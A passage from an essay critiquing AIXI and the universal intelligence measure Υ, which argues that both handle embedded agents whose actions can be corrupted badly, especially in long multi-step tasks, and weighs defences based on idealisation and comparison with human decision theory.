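AIXI would take the $10. Its hypotheses accept any action as an input, so it can always work out what would follow from taking each bill. AIXI's ignorance of its own workings hurts it in the radioactive room but helps it here. It meets the first standard easily because it is outside its world, whereas an embedded agent may lack a sound way to assign expected utility to the actions it doesn't take.

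It is unfair to criticize AIXI for failing to choose the best action for an embedded agent if nobody can say what that action is. But the comparison with hardened AIXI avoids this problem, because it requires only that both agents face the same radiation and that one ends up with more reward.

### An ideal that people don't meet either

The most natural defence of Υ is that it describes an ideal. Legg and Veness call it only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real-world agents directly. An idealisation can leave out radiation for the same reason elementary physics leaves out friction.

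The strength of this defence depends on how much harm the omission does. In "What makes a theory of intelligence useful?", Wyeth suggests that the assumptions of a useful theory should fail gracefully, so that a small departure from them causes only a small error. To check this for standard AIXI, suppose radiation changes a share ε of its choices in the radioactive room. Returning there is a mistake only if 1 − ε is less than the 0.7 it could earn elsewhere. The mistake then lowers its reward by ε − 0.3 per shift, which is always less than ε, so rare interference does little harm.

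Interference does more harm in longer tasks. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 only if 20 actions in a row succeed, and interference spoils each action with probability 0.05. The true chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Standard AIXI still expects to succeed for certain, so it turns down a safe reward of 0.7 for an expected reward of about half that. It will make the same choice next time, because the record of every failed attempt contains a wrong action that explains the failure.

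When AIXI's own assumptions fail, its performance therefore suffers slightly in short tasks and badly in long ones. Υ has a worse problem, since it gives the same top score to the AIXI with a reality check, which one corrupted action would disable permanently. Υ can still serve as an ideal for how well an agent learns and plans when its choices reliably take effect, but it can't define the best agent to have in a world where they don't.

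The other defence is that people share the defect. Wyeth points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, which its inventors meant for human decisions, also treats the decision maker as separate from the rest of the universe. When people apply it to a series of choices, they tend to assume they will fully control the later ones, even though they may be short of sleep or poisoned by then. The theory has still been enormously successful in economics and artificial intelligence. Wyeth expects its assumptions to be fairly accurate in most universes like ours, and recommends starting from them and correcting the flaws as necessary.

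This is a good reason not to regard AIXI as uniquely irrational. But people correct the flaw, at least when they know about it. For example, someone who plans to drink gives their car keys to a friend beforehand because they predict they will make a worse choice later than they would now. Standard AIXI would keep the keys, even if it had driven home drunk many times before.

The comparison is also a weaker excuse for machines than for people. Wyeth notes that humans can't rewrite their own brains in detail, so a theory of the best possible agent would be of little use to them. Engineers, however, can choose a machine's entire program before they switch it on. If a small change to the machine's definition would stop it from repeating a serious mistake, people making similar mistakes is no reason to leave the change out.
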